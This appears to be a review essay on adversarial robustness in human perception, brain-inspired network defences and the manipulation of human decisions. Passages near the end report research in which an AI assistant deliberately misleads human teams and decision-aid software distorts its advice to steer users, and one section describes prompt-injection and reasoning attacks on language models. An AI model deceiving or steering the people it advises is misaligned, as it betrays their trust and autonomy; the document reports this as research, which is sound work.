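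### Claims about supernormal stimuli for people

Popular writers often describe junk food, pornography and addictive media as supernormal stimuli for people. There is some evidence for the underlying mechanism. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* describes peak shift as emerging in people when they cannot easily use an explicit rule. Ross-Smith also cites a study in which people preferred exaggerated versions of certain physical features, but she is more cautious about the idea that art appeals for the same reason.

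To show that something is a supernormal stimulus for people, researchers would have to identify the natural cue, exaggerate it while keeping everything else the same, and find a stronger response than any natural version produces. Food is easier to test this way than pornography or media, because an experimenter can raise the sweetness or fat content in steps. High consumption alone is not enough evidence, since it could also come from low prices, large portions or convenience. Pornography clearly uses sexual cues, but people may use it because it is easy to get, even if it arouses them less than a real partner would. The case for media is the weakest, since a news feed or a game combines many rewards and has no obvious natural counterpart.

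A strong preference is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who chooses a very sweet dessert usually knows what it is, whereas a jewel beetle on a bottle is courting an object that cannot reproduce. Calling the dessert an error requires showing that the person would reject it if well informed and free of pressure. Many people do regret such choices, so the comparison is reasonable for them, but the gull experiments cannot show how often that happens or whether an exaggerated cue is the cause.

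## Extra processing time as a source of robustness

Many of the errors described so far occur when people judge quickly. Viewers in the 2018 experiment mistook cats for dogs after a glimpse, and readers accept a misplaced "no" before "ever" mainly when they judge fast. Perhaps the first pass through a perceptual system is prone to such errors and later processing corrects them. If so, engineers could make a network more robust by letting it compute for longer. But "later processing" can mean recurrent activity in the visual cortex, which takes a fraction of a second, or deliberate thought, which can take minutes.

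### What a mask interrupts

In recurrent processing, signals circulate within a visual area or return to an earlier one. Experimenters usually use a mask to try to separate recurrent processing from the first, feedforward pass. On the standard account, the first wave of activity has already moved on when the mask appears, so the mask disturbs only the recurrent activity that follows.

Recordings from neurons support this. According to *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, masks generally spare the early response in the primary visual cortex and suppress activity after about 100 milliseconds (ms). In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in people. They started the mask either 17 or 600 ms after a picture and trained a classifier to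 identify the pictured object from electrical activity at the scalp. From about 110 ms, the classifier did better when the mask came late. After that point, a classifier trained on one condition also did poorly on the other, so the early mask had changed the pattern of activity as well as weakening it.

*The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* argues, against the standard account, that a mask suppresses the after-discharge, a burst of activity that follows a picture's disappearance. The timing of this burst depends on how long the picture stayed on the screen, whereas feedback triggered by the picture's appearance should arrive after a fixed delay. If this is right, masks remove feedforward signals too, so errors under masking are weaker evidence that recurrence would have prevented them. A mask still cuts processing short.

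### Images that the brain solves late

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, looked for recurrence without relying mainly on masks. They tested 88 people, two monkeys and AlexNet, a feedforward network from 2012, on 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. Some objects were partly hidden, deformed or set against cluttered backgrounds. People and monkeys saw each image for 100 ms and then chose which of two objects it had shown.

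The researchers measured accuracy with d′, a scale on which 0 is guessing and 1.5 corresponds to about 77% correct for an observer who favours neither answer. On 266 "challenge" images, primates beat AlexNet by at least 1.5. On 149 control images, the difference was at most 0.4.

Electrodes recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. For every 10-ms interval, the team trained classifiers to identify the object from the activity, and noted when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys' choices. The median time to reach that accuracy was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images. IT began to respond to both sets at the same time, so slow transmission from the eye does not explain the 30-ms delay. A delay of about 28 ms also appeared when the monkeys merely looked at the pictures, which suggests an automatic process.

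AlexNet's activity predicted about 44% of the explainable variation in early IT responses but less than 20% in late ones. Networks with more than 20 layers and a small recurrent network predicted the late responses better. In a test with masks, performance was worse on challenge images than on controls at exposures of 34 to 167 ms, but not at 267 ms.

These results are good evidence that late activity helps with difficult objects, although the team did not switch off any recurrent connections. AlexNet failed on the images, but they were not adversarial because no one had altered them to cause that failure. Late activity that helps with a half-hidden elephant may not help with a pattern computed to look like one.

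### Networks that can take longer

Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, built a network that spends more time on harder pictures. Connections within each layer feed its activity back into the next time step, and after every step the network produces a probability pᵢ for each label i. It stops when the entropy of these probabilities, averaged over the steps so far, falls below a threshold. Measured in bits, the entropy is

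H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

With two labels, the entropy is 1 bit when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, 0.47 bits when they are 90% and 10%, and 0.08 bits when they are 99% and 1%. A threshold of 0.5 bits would let the network stop at 90% confidence, while a threshold of 0.1 bits would make it continue until its confidence was close to 99%.

Lower thresholds made the network slower and more accurate. When it could run all its steps, it classified 64.4% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 62.7% for a deeper feedforward network with the same number of parameters. The number of steps it needed also predicted how long 20 people took to decide whether a pictured object was animate. A version trained on more everyday categories predicted these times better than any feedforward network tested, though less well than people's times predicted one another.

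Spoerer and colleagues did not test adversarial images, and their stopping rule could fail on these images. Attacks often make a network very confident in a wrong answer, so it would stop early when it needed more time.

Later work also casts doubt on whether recurrence itself produces the gain in accuracy. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) hid, cluttered or scrambled pictures in 16 ways and showed them to people for 50 ms. Masks lowered accuracy on the hard versions but not reliably on the easy ones, as one would expect if the hard ones required recurrent processing. But among 15 networks, the larger ones did better whether or not they were recurrent, and recurrence had no significant effect after controlling for the number of parameters. A comparison of 15 networks could, however, have missed a gain as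 small as the 1.7 points in the 2020 study.

### The unrolling argument

Wichmann and Geirhos object to the idea that some tasks require recurrence. Suppose a recurrent network updates its internal state h from a picture x by the rule

hₜ₊₁ = f(W · hₜ + U · x),

where W and U are fixed weights. Running it for five steps gives the same result as a feedforward network with five layers that all receive x and all use the same W and U. Any recurrent network that runs for a finite time can be "unrolled" in this way, so recurrence does not let a network compute anything that a sufficiently deep feedforward network could not.

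The argument applies to adversarial examples because two networks that give the same answer to every picture are wrong on the same pictures. A white-box attacker can also follow the gradient back through all the time steps, as programmers usually do when they train recurrent networks. Extra steps therefore don't protect a network merely because they are recurrent. Depth alone doesn't protect it either, since tiny perturbations fool an ordinary ResNet-50 despite its many layers.

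Wichmann and Geirhos accept that recurrence matters for implementation. It saves memory in a computer and neurons in a brain, and lets processing stop early or continue. It may also affect what a network learns. Spoerer and colleagues trained an unrolled version of their recurrent network that could use different weights at each step. This version had 212.7 million parameters, compared with 28.9 million in the recurrent one, and classified pictures more accurately but predicted human reaction times less well. Reusing weights therefore led the network to learn a different solution, and experiments would have to test whether that solution is also more robust.

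The equivalence also assumes that the input stays the same. People who look at a picture for longer move their eyes and collect new samples of it, so their advantage may come partly from better input rather than from further processing of the first glimpse.

### Whether a longer look undoes an attack

People with unlimited time usually named the original animal in the altered photographs that Elsayed and colleagues showed to hurried viewers, which seems to support the hypothesis that extra processing time makes people more robust. But in the later test without a time limit, the perturbations raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 4 to 9 points under brief exposure. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that extra time reduced errors in general more than it reduced the specific effect of the attack.

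Perturbations computed on robustified networks are a harder test of whether extra processing time protects people. Gaziv and colleagues found them about as disruptive after 800 ms of viewing as after 100 ms, but their main experiment used no mask, so recurrent processing could continue after the picture disappeared. If the viewing-time tests also had no mask, even the shortest exposure left time for the late IT activity that Kar and colleagues measured. The result shows that a longer look does not restore the original answer, but not whether people saw the new object on the first pass.

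Adding masks at several delays could settle this. If the attack misleads the first pass and later processing corrects the error, a mask should make the attack more effective. If people need recurrent processing to assemble the new object from its altered parts, then extra processing helps the attack, and a mask should weaken it.

Extra time can restore the right answer only if the picture still contains enough evidence for it. A faint dog-like pattern on a clear photograph of a cat leaves most of the cat's features visible, but a perturbation that replaces those features leaves much less to recover. A viewer who studies the second kind of picture may only become more certain that it shows the new object.

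### Second thoughts about headlines and logic

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested whether deliberation corrects errors of judgment. They showed 1,635 people true and false political headlines. One group first judged each headline under time pressure while holding other information in memory, and could then reconsider without either constraint. A comparison group gave a single answer with no constraints.

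People believed false headlines less in their final answers than in their hurried ones, while belief in true headlines did not change in this way. Answers from people who were asked only once showed the same pattern, so the improvement did not depend on being asked twice. The study also tested a rival theory, that people use reasoning mainly to defend their own political side, which predicts that deliberation will increase political polarisation. However, polarisation was about the same in the hurried and final answers.

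Readers often know something that makes a false headline implausible, and they can use that knowledge if they have time to think. Deliberation should help much less when a false headline fits everything they know. The experiment did not test headlines designed to stay believable after deliberation, which would be a closer equivalent of an attack on a system that reasons.

In other tasks, people mostly use the extra time to justify their first answer. In *Dual processes in reasoning?*, Wason and Evans (1975) used cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides show B, G, 3 and 7, and the rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is not a 3 on the other". People tend to turn over B and 3, which is correct, and explain that a B paired with a 3 would break the rule. If the rule is instead "If there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other", they still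 tend to choose B and 3. The correct choice is now B and 7, but they explain that they are looking for a pair that confirms the rule. Wason and Evans concluded that people had picked the cards named in the rule and found reasons afterwards.

In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) asked people to answer reasoning problems quickly and then let them reconsider. Those who ended with the correct answer had usually given it the first time. Someone who answers correctly after long thought may therefore not have corrected a mistake, and researchers need to record the first answer to find out.

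### Reasoning models under attack

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it answers. Developers can let it write more, which increases inference-time compute, the computation used for answering rather than training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes attacks less successful against o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from their own company, OpenAI. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem when an attacker had inserted text meant to make it give a different number.

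The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although the researchers had not trained them against those attacks. But more reasoning helped less with harmful requests when the rules about what the model may answer were ambiguous. An attacker could then look for a version of the request that the rules seemed to permit, and reading the rules carefully would not expose a clear mistake. The team also found attacks on the reasoning, which made a model think less than usual or waste effort on unproductive steps.

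Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models could also benefit from longer reasoning, but only if the intermediate text was hidden from the attacker. If the attacker could see it, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because harmful material could appear in any step even when the final answer was safe. For example, if each step independently had a 1% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred.

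Written reasoning resembles recurrence in the visual cortex in some ways. The same parameters process the problem repeatedly, earlier results influence later ones, and harder inputs can get more time. The unrolling argument also applies, because a long chain of reasoning is a finite computation that an attacker with full access can study in full.

But visual recurrence works automatically on signals from the eye, and deliberation cannot override some of its results, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion. Written reasoning can apply an explicit rule, such as ignoring instructions found in an untrusted document, and check an answer against it. Because it uses words, it is also open to a kind of attack that recurrent signals in the cortex are not. Text that reads like an instruction or a plausible argument can redirect the steps meant to catch the error. Human deliberation has the same weakness when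 a deceiver supplies the reasons.

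## Defences copied from the brain

People easily recognise photographs with small perturbations that defeat ordinary networks, so researchers have tried to make networks robust by making them more like the brain. But the brain may be less robust than this approach assumes. Nobody has attacked a brain with full knowledge of its connections, and Guo and colleagues found single neurons in monkey IT slightly more sensitive to perturbations than units in robustified networks. Even if brains are robust, the property an engineer copies may not be the one that protects them. Attempts so far have copied the architecture of early vision, the random variability of neurons, or the way the brain represents pictures.

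### A simulated primary visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, began by measuring how well 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques. They then attacked the networks with perturbations far too small to see. Networks that predicted the neurons better also kept more of their accuracy under attack (r = 0.85).

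The correlation alone does not show that copying V1 makes a network robust. The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than all the others, although their training used no neural data, so their robustness probably produced the resemblance to V1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also links greater robustness to a closer match with V1.

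To test the opposite direction, Dapello and colleagues replaced the first layers of several networks with a fixed model of V1. They called the result a VOneNet. It processes a picture in four steps:

1. **Filtering.** Each filter responds to stripes of a particular orientation and width. The team drew these properties from published measurements of monkey neurons.
2. **Two cell types.** Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond only when light and dark fall in the right places. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts of the pattern.
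3. **Noise.** The model adds random noise to each response, with a variance equal to the response itself. Spike counts in V1 vary by about this much when a monkey sees the same picture repeatedly.
4. **Classification.** The remaining layers of an ordinary network, such as ResNet50, learn to classify ImageNet photographs from these noisy responses.

The table gives accuracy for the ResNet50 versions. The attack column is the average accuracy under six white-box attacks, with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255 and similarly small budgets under two other norms.

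| Network | Clean pictures | Blur, snow and other corruptions | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| With simulated V1 | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| With simulated V1 but no noise | 74.3% | 41.5% | 20.5% |

At these budgets, the simulated V1 protected against attacks nearly as well as adversarial training, lost less accuracy on clean pictures and needed no extra computation for training. But without noise, most of the protection disappeared.

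Noise alone was not sufficient either, since adding the same kind of noise to an ordinary ResNet50 produced less than half of the total improvement. When the team trained a VOneNet with noise but switched the noise off during the attack, over half of the gain in accuracy under attack remained, so the later layers had learned something useful from the noise. A plausible reason is that they had to learn to give the same answer to a range of slightly different responses to each picture, and the response to a perturbed picture often falls within that range.

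A model with filter properties drawn evenly from the biological range resisted attacks just as well as one that followed the measured biological distribution. For corruptions such as blur, however, *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) found a relative loss of robustness of 8.72% when the filters did not follow that distribution.

### A network built from a fly's wiring diagram

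An engineer can also copy the connections between neurons. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) attacked an existing model of the fruit fly's visual system that is wired according to the connectome, a map of the connections in a real fly. The model covers 64 cell types and has only 734 adjustable parameters, not counting a small decoder that reads out its estimate of motion.

Dhawan tested the fly model on moving stripes, searching for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that turned the estimated direction by more than 90 degrees. For stripes of low to medium contrast, this perturbation was 0.21 to 0.27 times the contrast. At the two contrasts with the most data, a perturbation about half as large was enough for a convolutional network with the same number of parameters. For larger convolutional networks, the smallest perturbation was 0.15 to 0.25 times the contrast, so most of the fly model's advantage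 disappeared. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring, because the fly model is also recurrent and had a different training schedule.

These perturbations are large relative to the stimulus. Stripes of contrast c differ from the average brightness by c/2, so an opposing pattern of about that strength would cancel them. The attack needed roughly half that strength, and Dhawan suggests that it concentrates opposite motion where the model is most sensitive. Random noise of the same size never reversed the model's answer in 660 attempts.

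### Why noise can exaggerate robustness

If a network adds new noise each time it runs, the gradient that a white-box attack follows also changes each time, and a single measurement may point the wrong way. The network then looks robust because the attack is poor, a problem known as gradient masking. The remedy is to run the network k times on the same picture and average the gradients:

g = (1/k) · Σ ∇L(x, ηᵢ),

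where ηᵢ is the noise on run i. Suppose that, for one pixel value, the average gradient is 1 and the noise gives it a standard deviation of 3. A single run then has the correct sign 63% of the time. Averaging 10 runs raises this to about 85%, and averaging 100 runs raises it to over 99.9%. An attack with many steps does some of this averaging anyway, so the correction matters most when the noise is strong.

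Dapello and colleagues averaged 10 gradients at each step of the attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, this lowered the VOneNet's accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%. In the paper's published reviews (NeurIPS, 2020), one reviewer worried that 10 gradients were too few and that the team had used only one type of attack. The team then tried up to 128 gradients on 500 pictures, and accuracy fell only from about 29% to 26%, while an ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.8%. A different attack on the version without noise gave nearly the same results as the original attack. The reviewer remained somewhat sceptical but supported publication. These checks make it unlikely that gradient masking explains most of the gain at this budget.

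Another brain-inspired defence, proposed by Fort and Lakshminarayanan in 2024, fared worse. Their ensemble receives each picture at several resolutions, with random variations, and combines predictions from different layers of the network. They reported accuracy under AutoAttack comparable to that of adversarially trained networks, but a re-evaluation found severe gradient masking, caused by both the randomness and the rule for combining predictions. Attacks adapted to these features reduced the accuracy to a small fraction of the reported figure.

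Standard tests can overestimate a defence even when they include several attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists one network whose accuracy was 72.08% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but 68.94% under an attack designed for that network.

### Imitating the retina and the structure of neural noise

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, imitated the retina's gap junctions, electrical connections that let current flow between neighbouring cells. Their filter treats each pixel as a cell with voltage Vᵢ. Light changes the voltage, and each neighbour j adds a current

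Iᵢⱼ = g · (Vⱼ − Vᵢ),

where g is the strength of the connection. A cell that is brighter than its neighbours loses current to them, which smooths out isolated differences. After simulating 300 milliseconds of this activity, the researchers passed each cell's largest voltage to an ordinary network.

With a ResNet50 trained on noisy pictures, accuracy was 75.7% under a one-step attack but 83.1% under projected gradient descent, which takes many steps. Many steps should do at least as much damage as one when both attacks have the same limit on how much they can change the picture, so this result is a warning sign of gradient masking. Yue and colleagues also report that the filter's advantage disappears when the training gradient can pass through it. They relate this to the lack of feedback from the cortex to the retina, but it may also mean that the filter mainly obstructs the attacker's search.

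In the cortex, the random fluctuations of different neurons are correlated. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) asked whether this structure matters for robustness in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. They attacked a small network trained on pictures of clothing and recorded how the attacks changed the activity of one layer. They then added noise that varied most in the directions of those changes and retrained the later layers on clean pictures.

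At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network with this noise in its second layer classified 54% of attacked pictures correctly. It scored 37% when the noise kept each unit's variance but not the correlations between units, and 26% when the noise was the same for all units. In the first layer, however, noise without correlations did best, and correlated noise did no better than noise that was the same for all units. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean pictures. How much protection remains in practice depends on how thoroughly an attacker averages over the noise.

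### Training networks to match neural recordings

Instead of building in properties of the brain by hand, researchers can train a network to represent pictures as neurons do. In 2019, Li and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 and mouse V1. They used a model fitted to the recordings to predict the neurons' responses and calculated how similar these responses were for each pair of pictures. During training, they penalised the network when its own similarities differed. In outline, the combined loss is

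L = L_class + λ · average of (sᵢⱼ(brain) − sᵢⱼ(network))²,

where L_class is the usual classification loss, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the responses to pictures i and j, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the neurons' responses to a pair have a similarity of 0.8 and the network's have 0.3, that pair contributes 0.25 to the average. The network became more resistant to random noise and adversarial attacks, but the pictures were tiny greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs.

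*Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) reviews this study and its successors. In 2021, Safarani and colleagues trained a network to classify small ImageNet pictures and predict responses in monkey V1 at the same time. The network got better at classifying pictures with 9 of 14 types of corruption, and the gains grew with more neural data. In 2022, Dapello and colleagues matched the later layers of a network to recordings from monkey IT. The network then predicted IT responses better, even for animals and pictures left out of training. Its behaviour also became more like people's, and it resisted adversarial attacks better.

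These gains do not prove that the network learned anything specific from the brain, because an extra training goal can improve a network just by keeping it from fitting its main task too closely. In one earlier experiment with V1 data, random numbers with similar statistics helped about as much as real recordings did, although that experiment tested classification accuracy and resistance to wrong training labels rather than resistance to attacks.

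Jain and colleagues matched a small network to V1, V4 and IT, using a separate penalty for each area. They tested 19 types of corruption but no adversarial attacks. The network improved on four, two or none of the corruption types, depending on how they measured the match. Randomising the neural data affected one of these measures strongly, another mildly and the third not at all. The case for copying the brain's representation therefore rests mainly on the IT study, where the better predictions for new animals are hard to attribute to a generic training effect.

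### The gains compared with adversarial training

An ordinary ResNet50 falls to nearly chance accuracy under perturbations of 1/255. Adding the simulated V1 let it withstand perturbations about four times as large, but it still fell to nearly chance at 4/255. At that budget, the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks tested by Reznik and colleagues kept between 42.2% and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Several are larger and newer, so their lead doesn't come entirely from adversarial training, but even the smallest, a ResNet-101, kept 42.2%.

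Adversarial training is the better defence against perturbations of a known size, but brain-inspired designs are more attractive when accuracy on clean images and robustness to unexpected corruptions matter. Dapello and colleagues suggest combining the two, since brain-inspired designs change a network's architecture and adversarial training changes how it is trained. If the combination worked, the simulated V1 would be useful even if it protected less well than adversarial training when used alone.

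### Whether robust networks classify as people do

Some evidence suggests that robust networks process pictures partly as people do. Robustified models are much better than ordinary ones as guides for making images that change people's answers and drive neurons. Robust networks may also share a trait of human perception, which follows a straighter path through successive frames of a natural video than the raw pixels do. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, found that adversarial training gave image classifiers straighter paths too, while brain-inspired front ends did so in early layers but not reliably in later ones.

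Model metamers test the resemblance more strictly. A metamer is a picture that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network. Researchers start with noise x′ and change it to minimise

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖,

where φ(x) is the layer's activity for the photograph x. For the network, the two pictures are then almost interchangeable from that layer onwards. If the network ignores the same differences as people do, people should recognise the same object in both.

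People often cannot recognise metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of AlexNet, one with a V1-like front end and one with extra blurring to prevent distortions when the network shrinks a picture. Both resisted attacks about equally well, but people recognised the blurred version's metamers far more often, so the V1-like version was less human-like by this measure.

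Metamers reveal differences that a network ignores and people notice. Controversial stimuli instead reveal where networks disagree about a label. To make one, researchers choose two classifiers, f and g, and search for a picture x that f assigns to class A and g to class B, by minimising

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x).

People then decide which label fits. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte applied this method to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When a robustified network and an ordinary one gave different labels, people tended to choose the robustified network's label. When both networks were robustified, the pictures were often unrecognisable, so people's answers revealed little about where they would draw the boundary between classes.

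Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among the outputs of an image generator, so every picture contained object-like shapes. On the pictures made to expose their weaknesses, the four robust classifiers predicted people's choices no better than chance, although people largely agreed with one another. The classifiers scored only 48.0% to 52.6% even when participants said they were certain, so people's uncertainty about the pictures does not explain the gap.

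Reznik and colleagues also checked that the test could detect a classifier that matched people. They simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, and that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

However, the search exaggerated the mismatch. The same four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures designed to make other classifiers disagree. Part of each classifier's failure was therefore specific to it, and people may have similar individual weaknesses that nobody can yet target. Even the 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures still agreed with participants less often than participants agreed with one another.

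Among those 17 networks, the larger ones and those more accurate under attack did not reliably agree better with people. Adversarial training stabilises a network's answers close to its training photographs, but does little to guide where it draws boundaries farther away. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the pictures in each class look like, as well as how to tell the classes apart. Such classifiers predicted people's choices better in the 2020 experiments, but nobody has yet tested them on controversial stimuli with photographs as varied as those in ImageNet.

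## Cognitive biases, confidence tricks and dark patterns

A person can perceive a situation correctly and still make a bad decision because of how someone presented it. For example, an accounts clerk may read every figure on a forged invoice accurately and still pay it. Such attacks have no perturbation budget and often no true label, so comparing them with adversarial examples requires a different test of success.

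An exploit of judgment is a reproducible way of presenting a situation that leads people to decisions they would reject if well informed and free of pressure. It differs from ordinary persuasion because it works without giving people reasons, or by giving them false ones. Ordinary persuasion can also be reproducible, and people sometimes regret giving in to it.

An advertisement that lists an electric car's price and range is persuasion because it gives reasons, even if the buyer later wishes for a bigger car. A film of the same car on an empty coast road gives no reasons and may reliably raise sales, but it isn't an exploit if most buyers would keep the car after learning how the film had influenced them. A default setting, the option people get if they do nothing, may or may not be an exploit. Automatic enrolment in a pension scheme and a pre-ticked box for travel insurance both rely on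 inertia. Many employees are glad of the pension, but a traveller who already has insurance would have unticked the box. The forged invoice is the clearest exploit of these, because the clerk would refuse to pay after learning who had sent it.

It is hard to establish what someone would have decided with full information. Researchers can explain the situation afterwards and offer the choice again, or compare people's decisions with those of a group that was fully informed from the start. Regret is weaker evidence because people also regret sensible decisions that turn out badly.

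### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built the closest known equivalent of a machine attack on human choice. They began with records of people playing simple games and trained a small recurrent network to predict each choice from the choices and outcomes before it. If π(aₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the action a player actually took on trial t, training minimises

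L = −Σ log π(aₜ),

summed over all trials and players. The resulting "learner model" serves the same purpose as the guide model in the image experiments.

The researchers then froze the learner model and trained a second network, the adversary, to play against it. The adversary controlled what the model saw or won, and scored points when the model behaved as the researchers intended. This training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with human opponents. Only the finished adversary played against people, so the attack had to transfer from the model to humans.

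In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and learned after each choice whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares, if any, would carry a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. This constraint works like a perturbation budget, since without it the adversary could have rewarded the target square every time.

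The 157 players chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. In simulation, the figure was 76.4%, so the attack was somewhat less effective on real people.

The adversary relied mainly on timing, placing rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it and on the other square when the player was unlikely to look there. Suppose that a player has a 90% chance of choosing the target on 50 of 100 trials and a 50% chance on the other 50. If the adversary places all 25 of each square's rewards on the 90% trials, the player will find, on average, 22.5 rewards on the target but only 2.5 on the other square. The player will choose the target about 70 times and the other square about 30 times, so the target will seem to hold a reward 32% of the time and the other square only 8%, although each holds one on exactly a quarter of the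 trials. The adversary also adapted to individual habits. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary put a reward there just after they had left.

The attacks depended on how a particular kind of learner responds to rewards. The researchers tested this with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. An adversary trained against Q-learning drew 73.4% of that algorithm's choices to the target, but only 58.1% of the choices made by the model fitted to people. The adversary trained on the human model drew only 55.2% of the Q-learning model's choices to the target.

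The second game tested self-control. Over 350 trials, players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol, which appeared 90% of the time, and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it set the order without using the player's responses. It moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, where people had made more errors in the original data, but kept them spread out so that players would not become alert. Players made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, a small but statistically significant difference.

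In each of the third game's ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The same method can also steer people towards a fairer result. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make the two players' earnings equal, the gap between their earnings shrank.

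Whether the players in the first game made a mistake depends on what one expects them to know. Every reward they saw was real and their preference fitted those rewards, so it was a mistake only given the rewards they missed.

### Later attempts to steer choices

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), a follow-up, measured what that preference cost players. The researchers entered an international competition that used the same game, with 100 choices and a payment of one cent per reward. They designed their algorithm by hand, without a learned model of the player, on the assumption that people like regular patterns. It rewarded the target at predictable, slowly lengthening intervals and broke off the pattern whenever the player tried the other option.

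Its 262 players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as in the 2020 experiment. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. The biased players therefore lost only about three cents, which gave them little reason to look harder.

The competition was meant to test whether computational models steer people better than psychological intuition does, a question its organisers discuss in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*. Technion UK (2025) reports that the most effective schedule came from a computational model called CATIE, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that both versions of their algorithm beat every other entry. These claims may concern different tracks, because some entries fixed all the rewards in advance and others reacted to each player. Either way, an attacker may not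 need a trained network for a game this simple.

A learned model of the target seems to help an attacker more when the task is richer. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant advised 25 human teams honestly for ten rounds and then tried to mislead them for fifteen. With 13 teams, it chose its attacks using a machine-learned model of the team, and their scores fell significantly below those projected from their first ten rounds. With the other 12, it used a hand-built cognitive model, and the drop was not statistically significant. The projection is an imperfect baseline because the teams might have done worse later anyway, but attacks using the learned model also did more damage than those using the cognitive model.

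Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, studied in theory how far such an assistant could control someone's decisions. Suppose a loan officer always averages her own estimate of a borrower's risk with the software's. If she thinks the risk is 40% and the software's owner wants her to settle on 60%, the software only has to report 80%. If she gave the software a weight of just one fifth, it would have to report 140%, which is impossible, so it could not fully control her decisions. Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general assumptions, software can learn such a rule from past decisions, even if its recommendations until then were truthful. They also consider a person who knows about the manipulation and responds strategically, without following a fixed rule.

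### Framing, anchoring and decoys

Exploiting the best-known biases takes no computation. Framing, for example, can change people's choices by describing the same outcome in different words. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die under the same programme.

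Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate towards it, perhaps because people start from that number and adjust too little. A decoy is an option included to make another look better rather than to be chosen. For example, a publisher that sells a basic subscription and a more expensive full one might add a third at the full price but with fewer features. Customers can easily see that the full subscription is better than the third.

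Some of these effects replicate better than others. In the Many Labs project of 2014, 36 research groups repeated classic experiments with more than 6,000 people. The framing effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half its original size, while the anchoring effect exceeded one standard deviation and was larger than in the original studies. Decoy effects are less reliable, occurring mainly when people compare options as numbers in a table, and much less when they see pictures or try the products.

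Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite work in which making organ donation the default raised people's willingness to donate by 16% to 57%. They also cite a meta-analysis of "nudges", small changes to how people encounter a choice, which found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished failures. That average pools very different interventions, so a few could still have large effects.

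The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected to treating such rules of thumb as defects, arguing that they use little information and often work well in the conditions people normally face. Starting from a number someone has just mentioned is usually sensible, because people seldom mention numbers at random. A doctor who speaks of survival rather than death may be giving a useful hint. Deceptive Patterns' *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, which describes how designers take advantage of biases, also accepts that these shortcuts have benefits. Those benefits explain why people keep using the rules, but an attacker can create the unusual conditions in which a good rule fails.

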